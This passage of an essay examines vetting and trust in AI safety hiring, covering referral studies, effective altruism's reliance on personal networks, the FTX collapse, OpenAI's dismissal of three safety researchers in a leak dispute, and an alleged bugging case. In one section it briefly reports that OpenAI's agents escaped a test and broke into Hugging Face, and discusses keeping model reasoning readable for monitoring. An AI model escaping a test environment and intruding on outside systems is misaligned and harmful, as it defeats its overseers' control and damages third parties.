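| Submitted each day's work | 76% | 66% |
| Submitted it on time | 74% | 63% |
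| Accuracy of answers | 36% | 33% |
| Applied to continue afterwards | 82% | 62% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The referred workers also already had better records on the site, but the gap in submission rates stayed at 10 or 11 percentage points after Pallais and Sands controlled for that. So the recommendations contained information that an employer could not have learned from a CV. J-PAL's research summary, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, reports that the most informative recommendations came from referrers who performed well themselves and knew the person they referred well.

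The experiments gave less support to the idea that concern for reputation makes people behave well. Pallais and Sands sent some referrers daily reports on their friends' work and hinted that a promotion depended on that work. These friends performed no better than those whose referrers got no reports. Referred workers did perform much better when paired with their own referrer to write slogans for public service announcements. But all of these jobs lasted days, and reputation may matter more between people who will share an office for years.

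Having a stake in the outcome, such as their reputation, does seem to affect whom people recommend. For *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012), Beaman and Magruder paid 561 men in Kolkata in 2009 to solve puzzles with coloured swatches, then offered them a fee to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the task. Some were offered a fixed fee of between 60 and 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus up to 50 more, depending on how well the friend did. When the pairs arrived, before the friend started, the researchers promised the second group the full bonus whatever the friend's performance, so that it could influence the choice of friend but not any coaching during the task.

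Men whose fee depended on the score of the person they brought were 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative, a large drop given that fewer than 15% of men overall did so. They were 8 points more likely to bring a co-worker. Men who were good at the puzzles brought people who were good at them too, but only when their fee depended on it. Men who were bad at the puzzles couldn't pick good performers under either arrangement. Beaman and Magruder point out that people rely on relatives for help when money is short, which gives them a reason to refer a relative for a job even if someone else would do it better.

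When an AI safety manager asks over lunch whether anyone knows a good engineer, the incentive is closer to that of the fixed fee. The answer has little consequence for the person who gives it, so an able colleague may name a friend who needs a job.

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) studied a grocery chain that introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen shops. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality, so raising them is not an obvious way to improve referral hiring. The programmes still cut staff turnover by 15%, mostly because employees who had not been referred stayed longer. They probably did so because they liked having a say in hiring. An employer could therefore get much of that benefit by consulting its staff about hiring, without giving their friends an advantage.

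### The few findings about honesty

Someone who submits work on time and stays in a job may still fail to keep a secret. Few researchers have examined whether referred people are more honest, and the closest studies have conflicting results.

The most favourable result comes from Kolkata. According to a registry summary by Beaman and Magruder (2016), able men whose fee depended on performance also brought in people who behaved more reliably in a *trust game*, in which one player can give money to another, who may return some or keep it all. The sums were small and the players knew researchers were watching.

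Referrals worked worse for the British colonial army in Ghana. Fafchamps and Moradi (2015), in *Referral and Job Performance*, found in the army's archives that referred recruits were more likely than others to desert, or to be dismissed as inefficient, as unfit or for misconduct. They attribute this to opportunism by the soldiers who made the referrals. Another summary of the study, on a University of Sussex page, is more cautious, qualifying the result with "if anything" and leaving out misconduct. The comparison with a nonprofit's staff is also loose, because soldiers under colonial rule may have felt little duty to pick good recruits for their officers.

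The most careful test of referrals comes from a South African lender, whose borrowers keep a promise when they repay a loan. In Bryan, Karlan and Zinman's *You Can Pick Your Friends, But You Need to Watch Them*, half of the lender's clients could earn a bonus for referring a friend who repaid a loan, and the other half for referring a friend whose loan was approved. After approval, the researchers dropped the repayment condition for half of the first group and added a repayment bonus for half of the second. This let them measure separately whether clients referred more reliable friends when their bonus depended on repayment, and whether friends repaid more often when the referrer would earn a bonus for it.

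When clients had about $12 at stake in a friend's repayment, default fell by 10 percentage points from a base of 20%. The researchers found no evidence that this incentive led clients to pick more reliable borrowers. A later version of the paper, *Referrals* (2014), describes this null result as imprecise, so the experiment may have missed some ability to choose well. Still, the clients seem to have been better at getting friends to repay than at predicting who would.

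That is a problem for vetting, which depends on predicting how a candidate will behave. A referrer could still restrain a friend after the hire, but only if they could see what the friend was doing. A missed loan payment is easy to see, but nobody tells the referrer when the friend copies a file. No published study appears to have compared how often referred and non-referred staff leak.

### Misconduct among colleagues

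People who arrive through the same network usually work together, so it matters whether they influence one another. Housman and Minor found signs of such influence among service workers, but strict supervisors could have produced some of that pattern. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) used mergers between American financial advisory firms as a better test.

Suppose two firms with offices in both Boston and Chicago merge and combine their offices in each city. If the first firm's Boston advisers have a history of misconduct, the second firm's Boston staff gain colleagues with bad records, while its Chicago staff don't. The Boston staff didn't choose these colleagues, and they came from the same firm as the Chicago staff. If they misbehave more often than the Chicago staff over the next three years, the new colleagues are a likely cause.

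*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) reports that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they met a new co-worker with a record of it. Each case led on average to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. Dimmock and Gerken add that people seem to pick up bad behaviour at work more easily than good. The risk was still low in absolute terms. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) reported in an earlier draft that 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger, so a 37% rise adds fewer than one offender per 100 advisers.

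In the draft, the researchers also tested other explanations. The effect remained when they excluded supervisors and when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county. They also ran 5,000 simulations that assigned advisers to branches at random, and none produced an effect half as large as the real one.

The influence also seemed stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. People who recruit their friends tend to build teams of similar people, so a bad habit might spread faster in a team hired through a trust network than in a mixed one. A financial adviser might pick up the habit of trading a client's shares needlessly to earn commission. Someone in an AI safety group might start telling housemates when a company plans to release its next model, which can come to seem normal if everyone in the house does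 it.

### The dispute over personal connections

Effective altruists have argued among themselves about relying on trusted networks. *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, a 2022 post on the movement's forum, was written by someone who had worked at BERI, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival, and it drew mostly on that part of the movement. The post noted that several large funders took no open applications and that a small group of funders supplied most of the money. It also noted that some grantees lived in group houses with the people who evaluated their grants, and that some part-time grantmakers funded their own colleagues.

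The author was least sure of this part of the argument because they had no way to compare the movement with other fields. After publication, the author also corrected some of the examples, which were out of date or wrong.

The post's case against hiring through connections is stronger than its evidence that the practice is unusual. A manager who hires a friend of a friend can quickly trust that person to share the organisation's values, which is useful for important decisions whose results take years to appear. The author worries that managers get used to this and run the organisation as if everyone in it were trustworthy, leaving no safeguards against someone who doesn't share those values. The author recommended advertising jobs more widely and being less dismissive of outside applicants, while still caring whether they believe in the mission.

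One critic replied in the comments that the author undervalued shared commitment. The critic argued that organisations drift towards what is normal elsewhere unless they make a deliberate effort not to, and that a better reputation does not justify making bad hires more likely. The critic also saw no reason to accept the drawbacks of being a large movement while it was still small enough for people to know one another. Another commenter thought most big philanthropies were harder for strangers to enter, because they either depend on powerful contacts or, like academic funders, favour people from elite institutions. By contrast, the commenter said, someone unknown could get noticed, and perhaps funded, by posting useful work on the forum.

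The author answered that having connections is different from sharing values, and that people use connections as a shortcut to find shared values. The author thought organizations would make *fewer* bad hires if they replaced "my friend is friends with this person" with evidence that the person cares about the mission. The author also guessed that about half of the similarity hiring managers see in members of the movement comes from shared jargon.

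Neither side offered figures on bad hires. The author seems right that the two things can be separated, and an employer who can check commitment directly has less need for a mutual friend. But both sides assume that commitment makes a hire safer, which is doubtful when it comes to honesty.

### Does sharing a mission show honesty?

Employers can learn little from a candidate's commitment to AI safety about which rules the candidate would break to advance it. People who believe their work prevents a catastrophe are probably harder to bribe, and money was the main motive for about half of the American spies in Herbig's files. But loyalty to a country or cause motivated many of the more recent spies, and a researcher who cares deeply about AI risk might skew an evaluation result so that ministers take the danger seriously.

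People can also fake commitment, and they have more reason to now than when hardly anyone paid for work on AI risk. Expressing concern about AI risk can help someone get a well-paid job with access to unreleased models, and they can learn the vocabulary from public forums in a few weekends.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 applicants would commit a serious breach, and 90% of the trustworthy applicants share the mission. If four of the five share it or pretend to, the risk among applicants who profess it is about 0.44%, only slightly below the 0.5% among all applicants. If only one of the five does, the risk falls to about 0.11%. In both cases, an employer who required applicants to share the mission would turn away about 100 trustworthy people, including some who only want to do careful work for a fair salary.

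Evidence of commitment is stronger when it is hard to fake. Someone who spent three years on AI safety before there was money in it, or took a large pay cut to join, has shown more commitment than someone who writes a moving cover letter. But Ana Montes kept up a false life for 17 years, so a patient infiltrator could take a pay cut. The founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, gave the movement very large sums. A test of past sacrifice also favours people who have been in the field a long time or who could afford to earn less.

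An interviewer might learn more by asking where the candidate thinks the organisation is wrong. People who have thought hard about AI risk usually disagree with their friends about some of it, while someone who is only pretending to care about it is safest agreeing with everything. Candidates who expected the question could also rehearse an answer to it.

### Unseen candidates and unmade reports

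Employers who hire through friends miss candidates they never hear about. When Pallais and Sands invited workers to apply for the first job in their study, 68% of the referred workers applied, compared with 6% of the random sample. Some of that gap exists because referrers named people they thought would be interested, but encouragement from a friend may also matter. Open Philanthropy's finding that its best applicants came through its own networks may partly reflect who was encouraged to apply.

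*Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, which reports an experiment run during a firm's recruitment drive in Malawi, shows how hiring through networks can exclude people without anyone intending it. Men referred few women, even when their pay depended on how well the person they referred performed. But they could name qualified women when the researchers asked specifically for female candidates.

Relying on networks can also leave people who lack them unsure why they were rejected. A commenter on the 2022 post had applied twice to a programme whose form asked for a referee, preferably one the organiser knew. The programme rejected both applications, and the commenter couldn't tell whether the missing connection was the reason. Someone replied that such a requirement was generally unhealthy and that they preferred the application form for EA Funds, which makes grants in the movement. Knowing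 the fund's managers clearly helps there, but it isn't required.

Closeness can also stop people from reporting trouble. According to the 2022 post, it is harder to notice what is wrong with the views of people one likes, and harder still to say so. The same must apply to conduct. Suppose five colleagues each notice that someone is mishandling confidential files, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 83%. If all five are the person's friends and each one's chance of reporting falls to 10%, the overall chance drops to about 41%.

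AI safety's small size gives people another reason to stay silent. A junior researcher who reports a director may be reporting a future employer, or someone who lives with the person assessing their next grant. Former employees of Nonlinear feared retaliation if they came forward. In a large industry, they could at least have moved to a company where nobody knew their old boss.

### Keeping the information and limiting the favours

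An employer can use what friends know about candidates without hiring only friends. It could begin with an open call and a work test that staff grade without seeing names, as Coefficient Giving does for most of its tests. This gives strangers a fair chance to show ability, provided the task avoids the movement's jargon, which would let graders recognise insiders by vocabulary alone. Recommendations should come after the test, so that they don't determine who gets considered. Grading a large pool takes time, which is the main reason small teams skip it.

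For a sensitive role, at least one referee should come from outside the community, ideally a former manager who shares no friends with the other referees. In the oDesk results, referred workers did better even at a firm their referrers had no tie to, which suggests that a recommendation from someone unconnected to the new employer is still useful. Outsiders may say less, and a 25-year-old who has only worked in AI safety may have to offer a professor or a manager from a summer job.

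The employer should also keep the person who vouches for a candidate out of the hiring decision. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2013) gives some support for this. When a chief executive had ties to other executives and directors through their appointments, fraud was more likely, detection was less likely, and the chief executive was less likely to lose the job if the fraud came out. Ties through a shared university, former employer or club made no significant difference.

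Owing someone a job therefore seems more dangerous than having attended the same university. The evidence is about company bosses and isn't experimental, so it can't show what would happen in a research nonprofit. But the precautions are easy to take. The referrer writes down what they know about the candidate and how they know it, then leaves the decision to others. If the organisation hires the candidate, somebody else manages them, and the referrer is never paired with them for a two-person check on model weights.

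This gives up the advantage that Pallais and Sands found when friends worked together. That seems acceptable for a role with access to model weights, but probably not for one writing a newsletter. In a team of eight, everyone may already know the candidate, so the organisation would have to borrow an interviewer from a university or another field.

How a manager words a request for referrals may matter as much as any of this. The able puzzle-solvers in Kolkata recommended other able people when they had a reason to, and the men in Malawi thought of qualified women when someone asked. A manager could ask staff for the best person they have *worked with*, and then for another who has never been to an effective altruism event.

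## Case histories from FTX and OpenAI

Nobody has statistics on how often people who share a mission lie to or steal from one another, so effective altruists argue about it mostly from cases. The case they discuss most is the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's best-known members.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and the 2018 walkout

Sam Bankman-Fried joined the effective altruism movement as a physics student at MIT. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, suggested that he could do more good by earning a lot and giving it away than by working for a charity. Bankman-Fried became a trader, gave away much of his salary, and in late 2017 started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Alameda relied unusually heavily on trust within the movement. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of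 the early staff also came from the movement, and some of its wealthier members lent the firm money to trade with.

By April 2018 the firm's other managers no longer trusted him. They complained that he kept poor records, took large risks without telling colleagues, and lied. They offered to buy him out, but he refused, so they resigned along with about half of the 30 or so employees. Mac Aulay later said publicly that she had left partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics.

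Bankman-Fried rebuilt the firm and launched FTX in 2019. Three years later, investors valued the exchange at $32 billion, and his charitable fund was paying for a large share of the movement's new projects. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had helped run the movement's institutions, led the fund, and MacAskill advised it.

In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX couldn't pay them because Alameda had spent about $8 billion of the money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

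### The warnings and why they changed little

Time magazine reported in March 2023, based on interviews with seven people and documents from the period, that several leaders of the movement had known about the complaints by 2019. According to Time, at least three people had personally warned MacAskill, and others had warned Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time. Those who gave the warnings described someone dishonest and careless with money. None said they had foreseen a fraud of that size, and one told Time there had been no "smoking gun".

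MacAskill told Time that he didn't want to discuss his recollections while an independent investigation was under way. In interviews in 2024 he said he knew about the split but understood it as a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the company, and that he had no idea FTX was misusing customers' money.

This is believable, because from outside the walkout looked much like any quarrel at a young company. People on both sides were members of the movement with good reputations. Those who stayed at Alameda and those who left gave different accounts, and a listener who liked both had no easy way to choose between them. Then the firm prospered, which seemed to refute the complaint that its founder was incompetent. Its success was no evidence against the complaint that he lied, but people seldom separate the two complaints when someone is doing well.

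Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, concluded that the trustees of the British arm had acted diligently to protect its money *after* FTX collapsed. Neither finding settles whether the leaders should have done more about what they heard in 2018, and no public inquiry appears to have examined that question across the whole movement.

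As a rough estimate, suppose that one ambitious founder in 100 would commit a serious fraud, and that half of the fraudulent founders, but only 5% of the honest ones, would see half their staff walk out in the first year. (Both walkout rates are invented.) Then a founder who suffers such a walkout has about a 9% chance of being a fraudster. On these numbers, concluding in 2018 that Bankman-Fried was a criminal would have gone well beyond the evidence. But a 9% chance is plenty of reason to look at a company's accounts, or to ask who besides the founder can move customers' money, before building a charitable fund on its profits.

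The warnings also stayed in private conversations, so they had little effect on what other people believed. In early 2022 about 40 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at roughly 1%. Most of them had presumably never heard the former managers' concerns. People who had heard them may have had good reasons to keep quiet, since a public accusation risked a lawsuit and an angry funder, and the former managers had no proof of a crime.

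### Benjamin Todd's revised view

80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as an example of someone doing good with a lucrative career, so Benjamin Todd, one of its co-founders, had more reason than most to reconsider his views. In 2023 he published a long list of things he had changed his mind about. He had acted as if members of the effective altruism movement were more trustworthy than average, and he decided to stop.

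Todd still thought the typical effective altruist was probably more honest than the typical person, but he worried about a minority who were able, ambitious and willing to deceive. He thought the movement should assume that this minority makes up more than 1% of its members. Nobody can easily tell who belongs to it, so membership is weak evidence that a particular person is safe. This agrees with the arithmetic for applicants who profess a mission, where the risk barely falls if most of the dishonest ones profess it too.

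Todd also lowered his opinion of the movement's ability to judge character, from unusually good to about average. Professional investors, who had strong reasons to be careful, lost about $1.7 billion in FTX, so the evidence doesn't show that effective altruists were worse judges than anyone else. Todd suspected that some effective altruists might be worse, because people with good intentions tend to assume others have them too, but he called this speculative.

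He advised cooperating by default but verifying, and making anyone powerful keep proper accounts and answer to an active board. He no longer expected decent colleagues to restrain a strong-willed person. His most relevant suggestion for vetting was to give small doubts about someone's character more weight and share them more readily, even though that means more gossip.

The drawback of that last suggestion, which Todd mentions only briefly, is that passing on every doubt in a small field would flag far more honest people than fraudsters. His advice about boards and accounts seems better, because it doesn't depend on anyone correctly guessing who the fraudster is. It would also have been more useful at FTX, where several people had doubted Bankman-Fried but no one had the power to examine the books. Todd thought better whistleblower protection probably wouldn't have uncovered the fraud.

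### OpenAI's search for a leak

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Unlike the FTX case, this one has no verdict, and the two sides disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong.

The dispute grew out of a technical question about how much of an AI model's reasoning should stay readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check that text for signs that a model is planning to misbehave. A company could make a model more capable by letting it do more of its reasoning internally, but nobody could read that part. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper on preserving readable reasoning before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was another of its authors. OpenAI therefore knew what they cared about when it hired them.

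Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

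Meanwhile Korbak was working with METR. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, with Korbak as the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak had to deal with him as part of the job. They communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

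On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was looking for a leaker.

OpenAI's security staff called several people, including the three researchers, into meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

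### The reasons OpenAI gave and the researchers' answers

A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied the next day. The Indian Express (2026) quotes the reply at length. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the three for their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

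The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Their accounts of what the company told them in person differ from one another:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed sensitive details |
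| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it's unclear what OpenAI objected to.

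All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source and says he never shares such information with reporters. METR has since hired him, and both METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

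Both sides are limited in what they can prove. The researchers can't show that they never passed on a secret, and the disappearing messages that might have supported them no longer exist. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without confirming what leaked or exposing private messages. It has also had a strong reason to deny that it punished critics, in a year when outsiders were already worried about its agents.

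The disappearing messages are weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the leaker was one of 25 people who knew about the design, and that 80% of leakers and half of loyal staff who talk to outsiders would use such messages. Finding them on one person's phone would raise the chance that this person was the leaker from 4% to about 6%. The company says it found something worse, which would change the calculation, but nobody outside can check.

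### Two ideas of discretion

OpenAI and the researchers seem to mean different things by discretion. For Korbak, a discreet person never passes on a secret and leaves no old messages on a phone for someone to steal. OpenAI's standard also covers which channel staff use, because an employer can't check what they told an outsider in self-deleting messages on a private app. Someone who fully met Korbak's standard could still fail OpenAI's by using such an app.

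They may also disagree about what counts as a secret. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from the material he shared, but a proposal urging companies not to adopt a particular design can suggest to a well-informed reader that some company is about to adopt it. METR trains its staff to avoid seemingly harmless remarks that let a listener work out the rest. Even a careful author might miss this risk, and an anxious employer might exaggerate it. None of this is evidence that the proposal revealed a secret.

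Employees who are unsure whether they may share something are usually safest saying nothing, but that doesn't work for someone whose job is to help an auditor. If Korbak had met every doubtful question from METR with silence, METR would have understood the Hugging Face incident less well, and he would have done his job badly. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Both goals are reasonable, and OpenAI needed to tell its staff in advance how to weigh them.

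Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced later in October, comes closer to doing that. It says employees *should* share information with METR, except in listed categories such as model architecture, which Anthropic says carries a high risk of leaking. An Anthropic researcher who gets a question from METR therefore knows to presume in favour of answering, unless the question is about the model's design. OpenAI suspected its researchers of discussing more or less that kind of information.

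The comparison is slightly generous to Anthropic, because it wrote its rules after seeing OpenAI's dispute become public, and those rules haven't yet been tested in a dispute at Anthropic. The exclusion also means that someone worried that a new design makes models harder to monitor couldn't discuss the design with METR, however serious the worry. A list of subjects doesn't establish which channels staff may use, so an employer that cares about channels also needs a rule that names the approved ones and sets how long people must keep their messages.

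### Earlier dismissals and later news

OpenAI had been in a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview that June, he said the company had cited a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 as its example of confidential content.

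Aschenbrenner had also written a memo in 2023 arguing that China could infiltrate OpenAI, and he gave it to some board members after a hacker stole details of the GPT-4 model from the company's internal messages, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story. He suspected the memo was a reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. In both the 2024 and 2026 disputes, the employee says he shared a safe document with people who could improve it, the company says he broke confidentiality, and outsiders see too little to judge. The similarity might mean that OpenAI treats critics harshly, or that people who care a lot about safety tend to share more than their employer allows, but these two disputes can't show which.

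*OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, reports that since the firings OpenAI has described its findings as a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become too frightened to speak openly to auditors. This is harder to check from outside, though Korbak says former colleagues have told him it is happening. Even with access to documents and systems, METR could miss problems it hasn't thought to ask about if employees are too anxious to volunteer them.

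If one of the three applies for another sensitive role, a reference from OpenAI might say that they mishandled sensitive information, which would normally end the application. But no independent person has tested the claim, and an employer that simply accepted it would be letting one company decide who can work in the field. The employer would do better to ask the candidate for a full account, and then ask their contacts outside OpenAI what the candidate declined to tell them. Someone at METR, for example, may know how often Korbak said "I can't discuss that". METR's staff presumably liked having a helpful contact, so they aren't neutral, but their account would be direct evidence of discretion in the job in question.

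### The hidden recorder

On September 30, while OpenAI was still investigating the leak, its staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have charged an engineer, whom the company hired in July 2025, with one count of secretly recording conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and everything below about his conduct is an allegation.

Staff found the device during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. According to the Korea Times, OpenAI said it used its own models to study the device and identify who had planted it.

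*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the rest of the evidence in the FBI's affidavit. The room had no camera and the engineer had no access to it, but other cameras recorded him nearby on ten days in September. About six weeks earlier, he had allegedly asked an internal AI tool which rooms held six or more people and where the company met outside partners. The FBI says a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors haven't charged, contains instructions for building a recorder. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him checking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second board. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

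The allegations grew in November. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings made throughout September, with transcripts sorted by date. They also found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. If the recordings run through the whole month, they began well before September 28, the date the FBI first gave for when he planted the device.

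Prosecutors have stressed his links to Saudi Arabia, where he was born. According to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family who wanted him for an AI venture there, and that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. They say his wife had to leave the United States because her immigration status was about to lapse, and that he was due to start parental leave. They have also described him as an over-curious tinkerer.

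The government hasn't charged the engineer with espionage. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, though a prosecutor later told the court that he had trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying there was no "spy story" before the court for now. The next day prosecutors asked a court to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) puts the hearing on December 3. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, but the defence may ask for a delay.

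### Did vetting fail?

Nothing public shows how thoroughly OpenAI vetted this engineer, so we can't conclude from his case that it vetted him badly. Reporters have described the stricter vetting that OpenAI introduced in 2025, but they haven't said which employees went through it.

Even if a jury convicts him, whether vetting could have caught him would depend on when he decided to record the meetings. The earliest conduct that prosecutors have described at OpenAI dates from August 2026, 13 months after he joined. If he formed the plan that summer, perhaps because someone offered him a job, even a perfect investigation in July 2025 would not have found it. Most of the spies in Herbig's files and most of the insiders in the British study changed after they were hired. If he joined OpenAI in order to record its meetings, a check on his contacts might have helped, but nobody has alleged that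 he did.

His case also shows how hard it would be to design a check around foreign ties. His lawyers say he had travelled between the United States and Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, which some of the graded vetting schemes that lawyers have proposed for AI companies would count as regular travel. But he is a permanent resident, and American export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens, so a scheme built on export rules might have skipped him.

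Other precautions look more relevant, whoever planted the device. A locked room and a camera would have made the device harder to hide, and more frequent checks would have ended the recording sooner. The internal AI tool could perhaps have flagged an engineer's repeated questions about where executives met foreign officials. According to Antena 3, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked it about meetings with a Saudi state-backed AI company. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone noticed those questions at the time.

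The company takes credit for catching him. In the NDTV report on its security lapses, a spokeswoman says its recent actions show the security programme "doing its job". Several former employees told the same reporters that the bug didn't surprise them, because they had complained about loose security for years. Both accounts can be right, since a routine check did find the device, but the person who planted it had been able to get into a room where he had no reason to be.

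### What a single case can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. FTX showed that a committed effective altruist could steal from customers and that the movement's leaders could fail to spot it. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI documents on behalf of China, which counts against the view that fears of theft from AI companies are exaggerated. The recorder case can't be used as evidence in this way yet, because a jury hasn't heard it.

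A case can also show how something goes wrong in enough detail to be useful. The people who left Alameda knew things that investors didn't, and they told a few influential people, who had no procedure for handling the information. An organisation can ask itself who would receive such a warning, whether they would write it down, and who would have to check it.

Case histories can't show how often people with a given warning sign go on to commit misconduct. FTX is famous because it ended in a huge fraud, while founders whose staff walked out but who were merely bad managers are rarely written about. In 2018, the complaints were among many warning signs, most of them about people who never stole anything, and they seem obvious now because we know the verdict. A list of famous insiders has the same gaps as the American spy files, which also leave out everyone who was never caught. If staff had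 skipped one check of a conference room, OpenAI might have had no known recorder case, and outsiders would have thought its security a little better.

For the same reason, we can't tell from the dismissals at OpenAI how often companies punish safety researchers under cover of secrecy, or how often safety researchers leak. People who already distrust OpenAI will probably take them as evidence of retaliation, and people who distrust activists will take them as evidence of leaking. Until someone independent sees the investigation file, neither group should be much more confident than it was in September.

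A manager can learn from a case by testing the organisation's own hiring process on it. They could write down what was known about Bankman-Fried in 2018, leaving out what happened later, and ask colleagues how they would have handled a job application from him. They should then do the same for a founder who faced similar complaints and turned out to be honest. If a proposed hiring rule would reject both, it may still be worth having for a job that gives one person control of the money or the model weights, but the manager will have seen an example of someone it would wrongly turn away.
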